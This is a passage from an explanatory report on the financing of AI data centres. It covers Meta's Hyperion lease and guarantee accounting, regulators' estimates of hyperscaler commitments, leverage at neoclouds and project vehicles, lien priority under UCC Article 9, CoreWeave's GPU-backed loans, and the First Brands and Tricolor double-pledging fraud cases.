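The liability that Meta records for Hyperion in 2029 may still be small compared with the debt that the rent supports. A tenant includes rent for a renewal period in its lease liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. Moody's notes that hyperscalers will not take over some of their new sites for two or three years, and that a renewal many years later will depend on a major hardware decision. A company can therefore reasonably put the probability of renewal below 70% and leave that rent out of its liability.

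If rent is a level $3.1 billion, paid at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 5%, four years of rent are worth about $11 billion when the lease begins, and 20 years about $39 billion. Meta records the $11 billion if it is not reasonably certain to renew.

A short term also makes it easier to classify the contract as an operating lease. Operating and finance leases both go on the balance sheet once they begin. But the tenant accounts for a finance lease much like a purchase with borrowed money, reporting interest and a gradual write-down of the asset. For an operating lease, it reports a steady rental cost and usually keeps the liability separate from its debt. Moody's includes both types in its measure of debt, so the classification makes less difference to a rating than to the figures the company reports.

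### Why the guarantee is not a liability either

A company that guarantees someone else's loan normally has to estimate the fair value of the guarantee and record it at once. But a tenant that gives a residual value guarantee in a lease records an expected payment only when it is "probable". Moody's points out that the lease must first end and the property must be worth less than the threshold. Meta has judged that a payment is not probable, so it has recorded nothing.

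The *Journal*'s strongest criticism was that these judgements seem to conflict. If Meta might well leave after four years, it looks more likely to have to pay out on the guarantee. If the guarantee gives Meta a good reason to stay, the renewals look more certain, and Meta should count more of the rent. Wallstreetcn calls this a logical paradox.

The accounting rules can allow a company to leave out both the rent it would pay if it renewed a lease and the guarantee that would apply if it left. Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60% chance that it will renew in 2033. That is below the 70% needed to record the later rent, so it leaves that rent out. The 40% chance of leaving is not probable in the ordinary sense, so it leaves out the guarantee too. The two judgements are defensible and consistent with each other. Meta can therefore record nothing for the years after 2033, although it will have to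 either pay more rent or bear the risk of a shortfall. Moody's reached the same conclusion about American rules in general, and may add an amount to its own measure of a company's debt where it thinks the reported liability is too low.

Meta disclosed in the notes that its maximum exposure to loss from the venture was $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. This consists of its $2.37 billion stake, the first $12.31 billion of rent, the full guarantee of about $28 billion and, by subtraction, about $3.3 billion that it still has to pay towards construction. The total is more than three quarters of the long-term debt that Meta reported on the same date. Meta would lose this much in an extreme case, if it paid four years' rent and then left, and the campus turned out to be worthless.

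The notes also have gaps. In its report for September 2025, which Moody's quotes, Meta said the guarantee lasted 16 years. It left this limit out of its note for March 2026, so anyone who read only that note would not know when the protection ends. Meta has also not disclosed the rent for the renewal periods. American rules do not require Meta to update investors on how much it expects the guarantee to cost unless a payment becomes probable, but Moody's thinks investors need to see any material change in that estimate.

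### Does this count as hiding debt?

Meta presents the venture as a way to build quickly and keep its options open. The economic case for it is sound. Insurers and bond funds often want income that lasts for decades, which suits a long-lived building, and outside owners share any gain or loss in the campus's value. All the main figures are in public documents, and the auditor approved them.

The structure also has drawbacks for Meta. Moody's notes that companies cannot sell leased sites or borrow against them, and this applies to Meta's campus. IFR reports that the bonds paid more than Meta's own debt, and that their price rose by about 10 points when trading began. On $27.3 billion of bonds, the first buyers gained about $2.7 billion, which suggests that the borrower paid more than it had to. IFR found this puzzling, because Meta did not seem to have so much debt that it needed to keep more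 of it off its balance sheet.

Critics answer that a company should not be able to carry most of a project's risk and leave the debt out of its accounts. The Straits Times article compares the practice with the off-balance-sheet finance that preceded the 2008 crisis. However, many of the vehicles that failed then had borrowed for weeks or months to hold assets that lasted for years, and they collapsed when lenders would not renew the loans, whereas Hyperion's bonds last about as long as the leases can. The comparison fits better where a vehicle depends on a short construction loan and has to find new lenders when the building is finished, a kind of refinancing that worried BIS staff.

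Rating agencies disagree about how serious the problem is. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that Moody's opinion put it at odds with S&P, and cites a warning that companies could suffer a "material" decline in credit quality. KBRA, which is less concerned, found that six of seven large AI companies had debt, including leases, below 1.5 times their earnings on the traditional measure, although new commitments were reducing their financial flexibility.

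KBRA also argues that analysts should not add up all commitments as though they were loans, which is a fair objection to some of the larger estimates. The strategist Larry McDonald put Meta's off-balance-sheet financing at about $600 billion, according to 金融界. That is far more than the total of Meta's leases that had not begun, so the figure probably includes some of its purchase contracts. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta had $454.52 billion of non-cancellable commitments at the end of September. Many of these are for cloud capacity, electricity or hardware, which Meta has to pay for but no lender has financed.

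Hyperion's debt is off-balance-sheet, but calling it "hidden" would be too strong. A careful reader can find the guarantee, the rent and the worst-case loss, although reported debt includes none of them. Outsiders can learn much more about Hyperion than about a private developer's vehicle, because Meta is a listed company and the deal is famous. The BIS's complaint about poor disclosure probably applies more strongly to private developers' vehicles.

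### When the tenant or its promise is weaker

IFR doubted in early 2026 that other companies could copy Hyperion, because another auditor might refuse to approve the same accounting. Meta itself repeated the structure within months. In July, Meta (2026) announced a venture with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, on almost identical terms:

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
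| Ownership | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Development costs | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Debt on the partner's side | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Guarantee threshold at the start | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Initial lease | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest possible lease | 20 years | 20 years |

In both deals, the threshold starts just above the amount of the debt, which is larger than the partner's 80% share of the costs. The El Paso deal does not settle IFR's doubt, which was about other companies and auditors.

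A similar structure can give lenders a much weaker claim if the tenant has a lower credit rating. Clifford Chance puts an Oracle-backed campus in Michigan, on which it also worked, in the same group as Hyperion, where the tenant guarantees either the value of the property or, absolutely, the rent. The firm does not say which Oracle chose, but the bond's rating follows the tenant's in either case. In February 2026 Moody's rated Oracle at Baa2 with a negative outlook, five notches below Meta. A lender to the Michigan site may have an equally firm contract, but it depends on a lower-rated company that, as its downgrade by S&P showed, has less room for further trouble.

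Two smaller projects show how investors compared a hyperscaler's guarantee with a direct lease. The same developer raised money for River Bend in Louisiana and Beacon Point in Texas about six weeks apart. At Beacon Point, a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating leased the space directly. At River Bend, the tenant had no rating, and a hyperscaler guaranteed its lease. Investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower at Beacon Point, which saves about $2 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. Clifford Chance thinks the stronger lease was part of the reason, but cautions that the timing and the protections against construction problems also differed. The gap is small, so investors seem to have treated the guarantee as nearly as good as a direct lease.

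Clifford Chance's weakest group is high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade. Here a hyperscaler's support is capped, begins only when the tenant starts to pay rent, or does not exist. If the builder runs late or the finished site is worth less than expected, the bondholders have no large company to cover the loss.

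## How much is owed, and how thin is the equity beneath it?

Companies owe more than $1.1 trillion that they borrowed in public markets for advanced computing, according to the Federal Reserve's November 2026 estimate, which Lichtenberg reported. More than half of this debt is probably less than a year old, given how much they borrowed in 2026. The estimate excludes private loans, which the Federal Reserve says make the full amount hard to measure. Adding Goldman Sachs's total for private data-centre deals since the start of 2025 would bring the figure to about $1.3 trillion, though some deals may be counted twice.

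Central banks published much larger totals in the same month, ranging from $3 trillion to more than $4 trillion. Most of that money is rent, orders and guarantees that companies have promised but do not yet have to pay, rather than debt.

### What the four counts include

Moody's made the narrowest count, covering only data-centre leases at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025. It found $969 billion of future rent, of which $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, according to *Off the Books*, a Shaping Tomorrow briefing on emerging risks. The other $307 billion is rent on sites the hyperscalers already use, and their balance sheets already include a liability for it. Adding the full $969 billion to their reported liabilities would therefore count the rent on those sites twice.

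The $662 billion equaled 113% of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it, which implies debt of about $586 billion. According to Fortune's *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data-center buildout*, this rent is expected to reach the balance sheets over the next several years, though discounting will reduce the amount recorded.

The Federal Reserve covered seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun, and more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract obliges a buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it no longer wants the goods. The Federal Reserve did not publish the figures behind these totals, so Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt them from each company's accounts for the period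 ending nearest 30 June. The newsletter reached $3.18 trillion:

- $1.14 trillion of leases that had not begun, with Microsoft's $329.1 billion the largest share
- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, including $707 billion at Alphabet and $279 billion at Nvidia
- $115 billion of guarantees for other companies, mostly from Alphabet, Broadcom and Meta

The reconstruction is close enough to show what the total consists of, although its lease figure is above the roughly $1 trillion that the newsletter read off the Federal Reserve's chart. Orders make up about 60% of the total, while guarantees make up only about 4% despite getting most of the attention. Not all of the total concerns AI, since Alphabet's figure includes contracts for content.

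The European Central Bank (ECB) counted more than $4 trillion in mid-2026, in the study by Puga and five co-authors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB's sample was the same seven companies plus Anthropic, and that its total left out reported debt. Both central banks used the same date, so the extra trillion or so must come from Anthropic or a difference in method.

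Including Anthropic can also lead the ECB to count one data centre twice. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon and Alphabet, among others. If Alphabet leases a site and sells the capacity to Anthropic, the total can include both Alphabet's rent and Anthropic's payments. Both are real obligations, but Alphabet can use Anthropic's money to pay its landlord. The same double counting happens when a hyperscaler orders chips from Nvidia and Nvidia orders the components for them.

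The Bank of England put the total at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that this total combines debt already issued with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (promises to provide money if another company runs short). Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

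| Count | Companies | What it adds up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, end of 2025 | Five hyperscalers | Data-centre leases | $969 billion, of which $662 billion had not begun |
| Federal Reserve, mid-2026 | Five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia | Leases not begun, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | More than $3 trillion |
| ECB, mid-2026 | The Federal Reserve's seven and Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments | More than $4 trillion |
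| Bank of England, published November 2026 | Five hyperscalers and SpaceX | Issued debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees, backup facilities | Just over $4 trillion |

The ECB and the Bank of England reached similar totals, although only the Bank of England included debt and only the ECB included chip makers. The seven companies the Federal Reserve counted had roughly $800 billion of debt. If the six the Bank of England counted owe about as much, their other obligations come to a little over $3.2 trillion, which is closer to the Federal Reserve's figure than to the ECB's.

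These totals go out of date quickly. Leases that had not begun rose from $662 billion to $1.14 trillion in six months, although the later figure covers two more companies. On 17 August, after the date of the Federal Reserve's chart, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that SB Energy is developing and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or stopped paying. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that this one contract nearly doubles the guarantees, to $220 billion.

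### Why a promise is not a loan

The Federal Reserve warns that its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. Suppose a company agrees to pay rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years, an undiscounted total of $20 billion. If it instead borrowed $12.5 billion at 5% and repaid it over 20 years, it would also pay about $1 billion a year, but its accounts would initially show a debt of $12.5 billion, because the other $7.5 billion is future interest. Adding undiscounted rent to debt therefore includes future interest in the rent but not in the debt.

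If the $662 billion of rent in the Moody's comparison starts in two years on average and is then paid evenly over 15 years, it is worth about $415 billion today at a 5% discount rate. That is about 70% of the five companies' debt instead of 113%. These assumptions are illustrative, but the obligation is large under any plausible ones.

Orders also differ from loans because the buyer gets something when it pays, whereas a borrower has already received the lender's money and owes all of it back. If a company orders $10 billion of chips and demand for AI collapses, leaving them worth only $4 billion on delivery, the company loses $6 billion. If the supplier never delivers, the company normally owes nothing. Most of these contracts will never appear as debt, because the company pays on delivery and records an asset.

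Guarantees cost nothing unless something goes wrong. A guarantee of up to $28 billion with a one-in-ten chance of a $10 billion payment has an expected cost of $1 billion. Across the whole sector, this kind of calculation understates the risk, because one slump in AI demand could trigger many guarantees at once, when the guarantors were also earning less.

The counts sort obligations by type, so they do not show what share a company could cancel. The available evidence suggests that most of the total cannot be cancelled. Take-or-pay contracts exist to stop buyers from cancelling, and Meta describes its $454.5 billion of commitments as non-cancellable. The company's rent total for Hyperion excludes optional renewals. If other companies report their leases in the same way, the totals contain little avoidable rent.

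Even a firm contract can change, because a supplier may prefer a smaller order to a lawsuit against its largest customer. A hyperscaler's bondholders would welcome such a cut in its future payments, but a developer's lenders would lose some of the rent that was meant to repay them.

### Which borrowers are highly leveraged?

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) refers to AI companies' "rising leverage", which is not the same as high leverage. Its graph for the hyperscalers compares their capex with their revenue and shows how much debt they sold, but neither measures leverage. Analysts usually compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings, or divide its earnings by its interest bill, a ratio called interest cover. For a project with no earnings yet, they compare the debt with the project's cost.

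#### Hyperscalers

Most hyperscalers have low debt for their size. KBRA calculated ratios of debt to earnings below 1.5 for six of seven large AI companies. Alphabet would have owed less than the cash it held at the start of the year, even including the bonds it sold in the first half of 2026.

Hyperscalers' leverage is rising. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS study from October, finds that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements fund a growing share of AI capex.

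Future leases will add to the debt even if the companies stop selling bonds. A hyperscaler that owes 1.2 times its earnings and takes on new leases worth another 70% of that debt would owe about twice its earnings. Many companies with good credit ratings carry that much. The danger is that earnings could fall while new leases are still adding to the debt.

Oracle, by contrast, has $149 billion of long-term debt and would have to earn about $100 billion a year, far more than it does, to bring that debt below 1.5 times its earnings. Its low credit rating is consistent with high leverage.

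#### Neoclouds and contractors

None of the four counts includes a specialist neocloud such as CoreWeave. These companies' leverage ratios on the day they borrow can be misleading, because the chips they buy lose value quickly. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with a $700 million loan. If the chips lose a fifth of their original price each year and the neocloud repays $100 million a year, then after three years it owes $400 million on chips worth $400 million and has no equity left in them, even if AI demand hasn't fallen.

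Lenders seem to recognise the risk. The Bank of England reported wider credit spreads among lower-rated borrowers linked to AI. GPU makers' resale guarantees are another sign of this, since lenders would need them less if the borrowers had more equity.

The BIS describes contractors' balance sheets as weak but gives no ratio. A contractor's leverage can rise sharply without new borrowing. One that owes $300 million and earns $100 million a year has debt of three times its earnings. If a hyperscaler cancels a project and the contractor's earnings halve, the ratio rises to six.

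#### Project vehicles

Special-purpose vehicles have the highest leverage, at least in the deals with published figures. The debt on Blue Owl's side equals about 101% of Hyperion's development cost, and the debt on BlackRock's side equals about 89% of El Paso's.

Hyperion's income also leaves little to spare after debt payments. Lichtenberg reports that the bonds yielded 6.58%, which implies interest of about $1.8 billion a year. Meta's initial rent averages about $3.1 billion a year. If Blue Owl's side receives 80% of that, in line with its ownership, its share will be about $2.5 billion, or 1.4 times the interest. But it must also repay the principal. Repaying $27.3 billion with interest at 6.58% in 20 equal yearly payments would take about $2.5 billion a year, almost exactly the income available.

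This rough calculation, which assumes level rent and ignores running costs, suggests that the partners set the rent to cover little more than repaying the debt. Lenders to an ordinary office building would want a wider margin, but Hyperion's lenders could accept a narrow one because of Meta's guarantee. A private developer with the same ratios and no guarantee would be a far riskier borrower.

### When the owner has borrowed too

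A project's leverage ratio leaves out any money its owners borrowed to buy their stake. In a hypothetical $10 billion data centre, lenders provide 85% of the money, or $8.5 billion, and an investment fund provides the other $1.5 billion as equity. But the fund borrowed half of that $1.5 billion from another lender, so only $0.75 billion is its own.

Neither loan looks extreme to the lender that made it. The project lenders see equity of 15%, and the fund's lender sees a borrower that has put up half of the price. Together, however, the two loans come to $9.25 billion, or 92.5% of the site's value. A fall of 7.5% wipes out the fund's own money:

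| Fall in the site's value | Fund's own money left | Loss to the fund's lender | Loss to the project lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.75 billion | none | none |
| 5% | $0.25 billion | none | none |
| 7.5% | nothing | none | none |
| 10% | nothing | $0.25 billion | none |
| 15% | nothing | $0.75 billion | none |
| 20% | nothing | $0.75 billion | $0.5 billion |

The fund takes this risk because borrowing raises its return. Suppose the site earns 8% a year, or $800 million, and the project lenders charge 6%. After $510 million of interest, $290 million is left, a return of 19% on $1.5 billion of equity. If the fund pays 9% on its own loan, it keeps about $222 million, a return of 30% on its own money.

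The losses in the table assume somebody has to sell the site or repay a loan at the lower value. If the tenant keeps paying and no loan falls due, the fund can wait for the value to recover. A residual value guarantee could also cover some of the fall. But the fund's lender may have the right to demand more collateral when the value drops, which could force a sale the project lenders did not want.

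There is little public evidence on how common such stacking is in data centres. The BIS's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) examined business development companies, American investment funds that mostly lend to smaller firms, and concluded that their low leverage might limit the spread of losses. But the study covered loans to software companies, so it does not show how much the owners of data centres have borrowed.

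Stacking can hurt the project lenders well before the site's value falls by 15%. Suppose the value has fallen by 10%, construction is running late, and the project needs another $300 million. The site still has $0.5 billion of equity on paper, so the project lenders might expect the fund that owns it to pay. But the fund owes $0.75 billion against that stake, and most of the benefit of any new money it put in would go to its own lender, so it has good reason to refuse. The project lenders may not have known about the fund's loan.

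## How could the same asset be pledged twice, and has it happened?

American law generally allows a borrower to pledge the same asset twice. The main public register lists claims by borrower rather than by individual chip, so a lender searching it finds claims against the company as a whole. Pledging an asset twice is ordinary finance when both lenders know about each other and agree who gets paid first, but it may be fraud if the borrower hides one loan from the other lender.

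Concealed double pledging has happened recently outside AI. The car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor collapsed in September 2025. Former executives of both companies have pleaded guilty to fraud, and one from First Brands told a judge that he had double-pledged collateral. The BIS cites no such case involving AI chips or data centres.

### What an AI borrower can pledge

Several companies may own parts of one AI project, and each can borrow against its own part. The way a lender protects its claim against other lenders depends on the type of property:

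| Collateral | Usual owner | How a lender protects its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Neocloud or its SPV | Filing in a state register |
| Customer contracts | Neocloud or its SPV | Filing in a state register |
| Land and building | Developer or its SPV | Mortgage in the county land records |
| Rent | Developer or its SPV | Assignment in the county land records |
| Power rights, such as a grid-connection agreement | Developer or its SPV | Filing, often with the utility's consent to a transfer |
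| Bank accounts | Any borrower | Agreement that gives the lender control of the account |
| Shares in the SPV | The SPV's parent company | Filing, or possession of the share certificates |

Claims can overlap by accident. Suppose a neocloud bolts cooling units to the floor of a rented hall. The neocloud's lender may have a lien on all its equipment, and the landlord's mortgage may cover everything fixed to the building. Both lenders could then claim the cooling units. Lenders usually prevent this by having the landlord and its lender sign a waiver.

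### CoreWeave's chip-backed loans

CoreWeave buys many of its chips with delayed-draw term loans, which let it borrow in instalments as it needs the money. It links each loan to particular customers. In July 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan for equipment to serve OpenAI under a long-term agreement.

A much larger loan of $8.5 billion followed in March 2026. The collateral was computing equipment and one customer's contract, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal. Moody's rated the loan A3, which made it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. Lenders in such a deal expect the customer's payments to cover the loan. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and rent them out or sell them.

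The American Bazaar reported that CoreWeave could draw about $7.5 billion at first and the rest of the loan as the data-centre assets stabilised. The interest rate was fixed at about 5.9% on part of the loan and set at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the rest. The article called it a seven-year loan but gave a maturity date of March 2032, six years after the deal closed. It said CoreWeave had not disclosed specific covenants.

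Covenants are promises that the borrower makes for the life of a loan. In a secured equipment loan, they typically require the borrower to insure the equipment, report regularly to the lender and keep its income above some multiple of its loan payments. A negative pledge is a covenant not to offer the same collateral to anyone else. If the borrower breaks it, the first lender can usually demand immediate repayment, but from a borrower that may already be in trouble, and the second lender's lien is generally still valid.

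CoreWeave's later loans moved further from the model of one loan for one customer. In May, CoreWeave (2026) borrowed $3.1 billion against two customer contracts, in the first loan of this kind that banks sold to a broad group of investors. Moody's rated it Ba2, five notches below the March loan. In August, CoreWeave took out another loan, for $2.6 billion, with the same rating. Until then, the customer contracts behind its delayed-draw loans had lasted until the loans matured. The August loan lasts about five years, but the contracts behind it average three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026).

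CoreWeave did not publish a repayment schedule in its announcement. If, for example, it repaid the full $2.6 billion in five equal yearly instalments, it would still owe about $1.04 billion when the average contract ended, with two years of repayments left. It would need new income from the same chips to repay that money. CoreWeave may renew the contracts or rent the capacity to other customers, if it meets criteria in the credit agreement.

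CoreWeave did not name the customers whose contracts back the August loan. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, had signed those take-or-pay contracts, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

When a borrower replaces one customer with another, part of the collateral changes, and the lenders have to check that the new contract does not already secure a different loan. This is a general weakness of lending against short contracts. Nothing in these announcements suggests that CoreWeave has pledged any contract or chip twice.

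### How American law ranks two lenders

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in some form, governs most liens on movable property and contract income. A lien normally takes effect against the borrower once the borrower has signed an agreement describing the collateral, the lender has provided or promised the money, and the borrower has rights in the property.

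The lender must usually take another step, called perfection, to protect itself against other creditors. For chips, this means filing a short public notice in the state where the borrower is incorporated. If a Delaware company keeps its chips in Texas, the lender files in Delaware. If the lender never files and the borrower goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy trustee can usually cancel the lien, leaving the lender with only an unsecured claim.

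Lenders normally rank by the date they filed or perfected, whichever came first. Suppose Lender A lends on Monday but waits until Friday to file, while Lender B lends and files on Wednesday. B ranks ahead of A, even if B knew about A's loan. A careful lender therefore files before handing over any money, which the law allows if the borrower agrees.

Some exceptions matter for AI borrowers. A lender that pays for new equipment can outrank an older lien on all the company's equipment if it files within 20 days of delivery. Without this rule, a neocloud could struggle to finance new chips if its first lender had a lien on all its current and future assets. For a bank account, a lender that controls the account ranks ahead of one that does not. Lenders can also agree on a different order.

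The public notice contains very little. It has to name the borrower and the lender and indicate the collateral, for which the words "all assets" are enough. It does not have to include:

- the amount of the loan, or whether the lender has paid out any money
- the serial numbers of the chips
- the location of the equipment
- the covenants or the date of repayment

A search for a neocloud might turn up two notices, one covering "all assets" and the other equipment for a particular customer. The two lenders may have agreed on which is repaid first, or divided the chips between them. The notices don't show whether they did either, because the details are in private contracts. A notice may also remain in the register after the borrower has repaid the loan. It normally expires after five years, so a lender with a six-year loan has to remember to renew it.

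Lenders search for liens by the borrower's name, so they can miss a lien on equipment that has changed hands. If a company moves its chips into a new SPV without its lender's consent, the lien normally follows the chips, but the notice stays under the old owner's name. A new lender that searches only for the SPV will not find the notice. It also has to search for the previous owner and get a release from that owner's lender.

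Buildings are harder to pledge twice in secret, because a recorded mortgage describes a particular piece of land and a second lender's title search should find it. The risk of a hidden second pledge therefore comes mostly from the chips and contracts, which also make up most of the value.

### Four ways to pledge one asset more than once

The most ordinary way to pledge an asset twice is to give two lenders openly ranked liens on it. A first lender might advance $60 million against a site worth $100 million, and a second might add $20 million at a higher interest rate because it is repaid only after the first. The lenders sign an agreement that sets out who can seize the site and when. The second lender may still lose its money, but it knows the risk when it sets its rate.

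Lenders can also have claims on different layers of one project. One can lend against the chips, another against the building, and a third against the shares in an SPV. If the SPV fails, the lender with a claim on its shares can take it over, but the SPV's own creditors must still be paid first. Beignet, the company that issued the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus, is also one layer above the venture that will own the buildings.

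Several loans in a layered project may depend on the same income, even if nobody has strictly pledged the same asset twice. Suppose an AI lab pays a neocloud $100 million a year. The neocloud pays $25 million to its landlord, $15 million for power and staff, and $55 million on its chip loan. The landlord uses the rent to repay its own lender. If the AI lab's payments fall to $80 million and the neocloud keeps paying its rent and running costs, it will be $15 million short on the chip loan. If it stops paying rent instead, the landlord's lender may bear the loss. Either lender could have studied its own loan carefully without seeing how much the other lender depended on the same customer.

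A lender can also reuse a borrower's collateral to borrow money itself. This is common with shares and bonds, which a lender can hold. Chips stay in the borrower's data centre, so a private credit fund would normally pledge the loan instead. Suppose a fund lends a neocloud $80 million against chips, then pledges that loan to a bank and borrows $50 million. The neocloud still owes only $80 million. If it defaults and the chips sell for $60 million, the fund repays the bank and keeps $10 million. If they sell for $40 million, the bank is $10 million short unless the fund can pay from other money.

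In concealed double pledging, at least one lender has relied on false information. The borrower may put the same chip on two lists of collateral, or tell a new lender that nobody else has a claim on it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the borrower intended to deceive. A mistake in a list can cause the same loss without being a crime.

The BIS warned only of "risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times", which could cover any of these arrangements. It probably meant concealed or accidental overlap, which fits both the wording and the complaint about poor disclosure, although the BIS does not accuse anyone of deception. Openly ranked liens are the least likely meaning, since the lenders have agreed to them. A lender's reuse of its loans fits the wording, but the BIS was discussing deals between technology companies and developers. Layered claims fit that context well but usually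 involve different assets.

### What the second lender loses

Suppose two lenders each advance $80 on an asset worth $100, and each believes it is the only one. Each expects to be safe unless the asset loses more than a fifth of its value. In fact the borrower owes $160, and the lender that filed second is in trouble from the first day:

| Asset sells for | What each lender expected to recover | First in rank recovers | Second in rank recovers |
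|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 (100%) | $80 (100%) | $20 (25%) |
| $80 | $80 (100%) | $80 (100%) | nothing |
| $60 | $60 (75%) | $60 (75%) | nothing |

If the asset sells for $60, the lender first in rank recovers 75% of its loan, as it had expected. The other lender had expected the same but recovers nothing. Together they lose $100, five times the $20 that a single lender would have lost.

The table applies when the lenders know who ranks first. If the borrower kept poor records, the lenders may have to pay lawyers and accountants for years to find out, while the asset loses value.

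### First Brands

First Brands owned more than 25 car-parts brands, including FRAM and Prestone, and had yearly sales of roughly $5 billion. According to *First Brands After Conversion* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the company had $6.1 billion of ordinary debt and also reported about $2.3 billion of borrowing through SPVs and $2.3 billion of factoring (selling unpaid invoices to a financier to get cash sooner). The categories overlapped, and nobody could reconcile them.

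In January 2026, prosecutors charged the company's founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with fraud. They allege that the brothers used fake and inflated invoices and pledged some collateral two or three times. Both pleaded not guilty. The Department of Justice said creditors faced losses in the billions.

Two other former executives have pleaded guilty. Peter Brumbergs told the judge he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and double-pledged collateral, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). His admission is much stronger evidence than an accusation because it incriminates him, though he is cooperating with prosecutors and may hope for a lighter sentence. Stephen Graham, the former finance chief, pleaded guilty in March to bank fraud and other charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Ex-CFO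 Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers* (2026).

The bankruptcy court has not decided how much collateral First Brands pledged twice, or whose claim comes first. It appointed an examiner, Martin De Luca, who produced an interim report in April. Nelson Mullins notes that his interim work left the disputes over ownership and priority unresolved. In June the judge, Christopher Lopez, refused to raise De Luca's budget from $7 million to $10 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brand Examiner Loses Bid for More Funds in Fraud Probe* (2026).

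On 24 August 2026, Lopez rejected the company's plan to repay creditors, which relied on winning lawsuits against former insiders and others. The estate would have needed $1.9 billion to $2 billion from those lawsuits just to pay the costs of the bankruptcy and other priority claims in full. On 1 September he moved the remaining cases into Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells whatever is left. Lopez said the roughly $1.1 billion of new money that lenders had put in to keep the business going during the bankruptcy was "basically gone", BankruptcyData reported.

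Lopez rejected the plan partly because the bankruptcy lenders wanted to use the debt they were owed to pay for the company's right to bring certain lawsuits. Their lien covered only the proceeds of those lawsuits, not the lawsuits themselves. By the same reasoning, where lenders have layered claims on a neocloud, one with a lien only on customer payments could not use its debt to bid for the chips that generate them.

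### Tricolor

Tricolor, based in Texas, sold used cars and lent to buyers with poor credit. It funded the car loans with bank credit lines and bonds, using the loans as collateral. In SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026), the US securities regulator accuses three former executives of pledging hundreds of millions of dollars of these loans more than once. Tricolor allegedly told bond investors that the loans were free of other liens when its executives knew that many were not, or soon would not be. Tricolor still owed bond investors more than $945 million when it failed. Prosecutors say it also owed lenders about $923 million, according to Cadwalader, a law firm.

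Prosecutors allege that Tricolor pledged $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion, according to *Trial date set for October for Tricolor executives* from NIADA, a trade association for car dealers. If so, more than a third of the pledged collateral did not exist or had already been pledged. The company that took over the collection of Tricolor's loans found about 70,000, not the roughly 100,000 Tricolor had reported, according to GlobalCapital's *Servicer view of 'largest Chapter 7 bankruptcy in history'*. Double pledging may not explain the whole difference, because Tricolor's bankruptcy trustee alleges that some of the loans were fictitious.

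Three former Tricolor executives have pleaded guilty. The finance chief, Jerome Kollar, and a finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, did so in December 2025, according to the Department of Justice. David Goodgame, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty on 24 June 2026, Transport Topics reported in *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty to Fraud Charges*.

Daniel Chu, the founder, pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argue that the case depends on Kollar and that Kollar has every reason to blame him (National Law Review, *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder*, 2026). The judge had set his trial for 19 October 2026, with 1 February 2027 as a backup date. In August the judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise (Law360, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*). The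 charges were still unproven in late September, when Chu asked the court to exclude evidence from searches of his communications (Law360, *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case*).

Tricolor's lenders included some of the world's largest banks. JPMorgan Chase wrote off $170 million, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, admitted that the bank had made mistakes.

### Has it happened with AI chips or data centres?

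Concealed double pledging is possible in AI lending but has not been documented. The BIS gives no example from the AI sector, and neither First Brands nor Tricolor borrowed against AI equipment. CoreWeave's loans show that lenders accept chips and customer contracts as collateral, but not that any of it was pledged twice. Double pledging could still have gone undetected, since First Brands and Tricolor allegedly deceived their lenders for about seven years before they collapsed.

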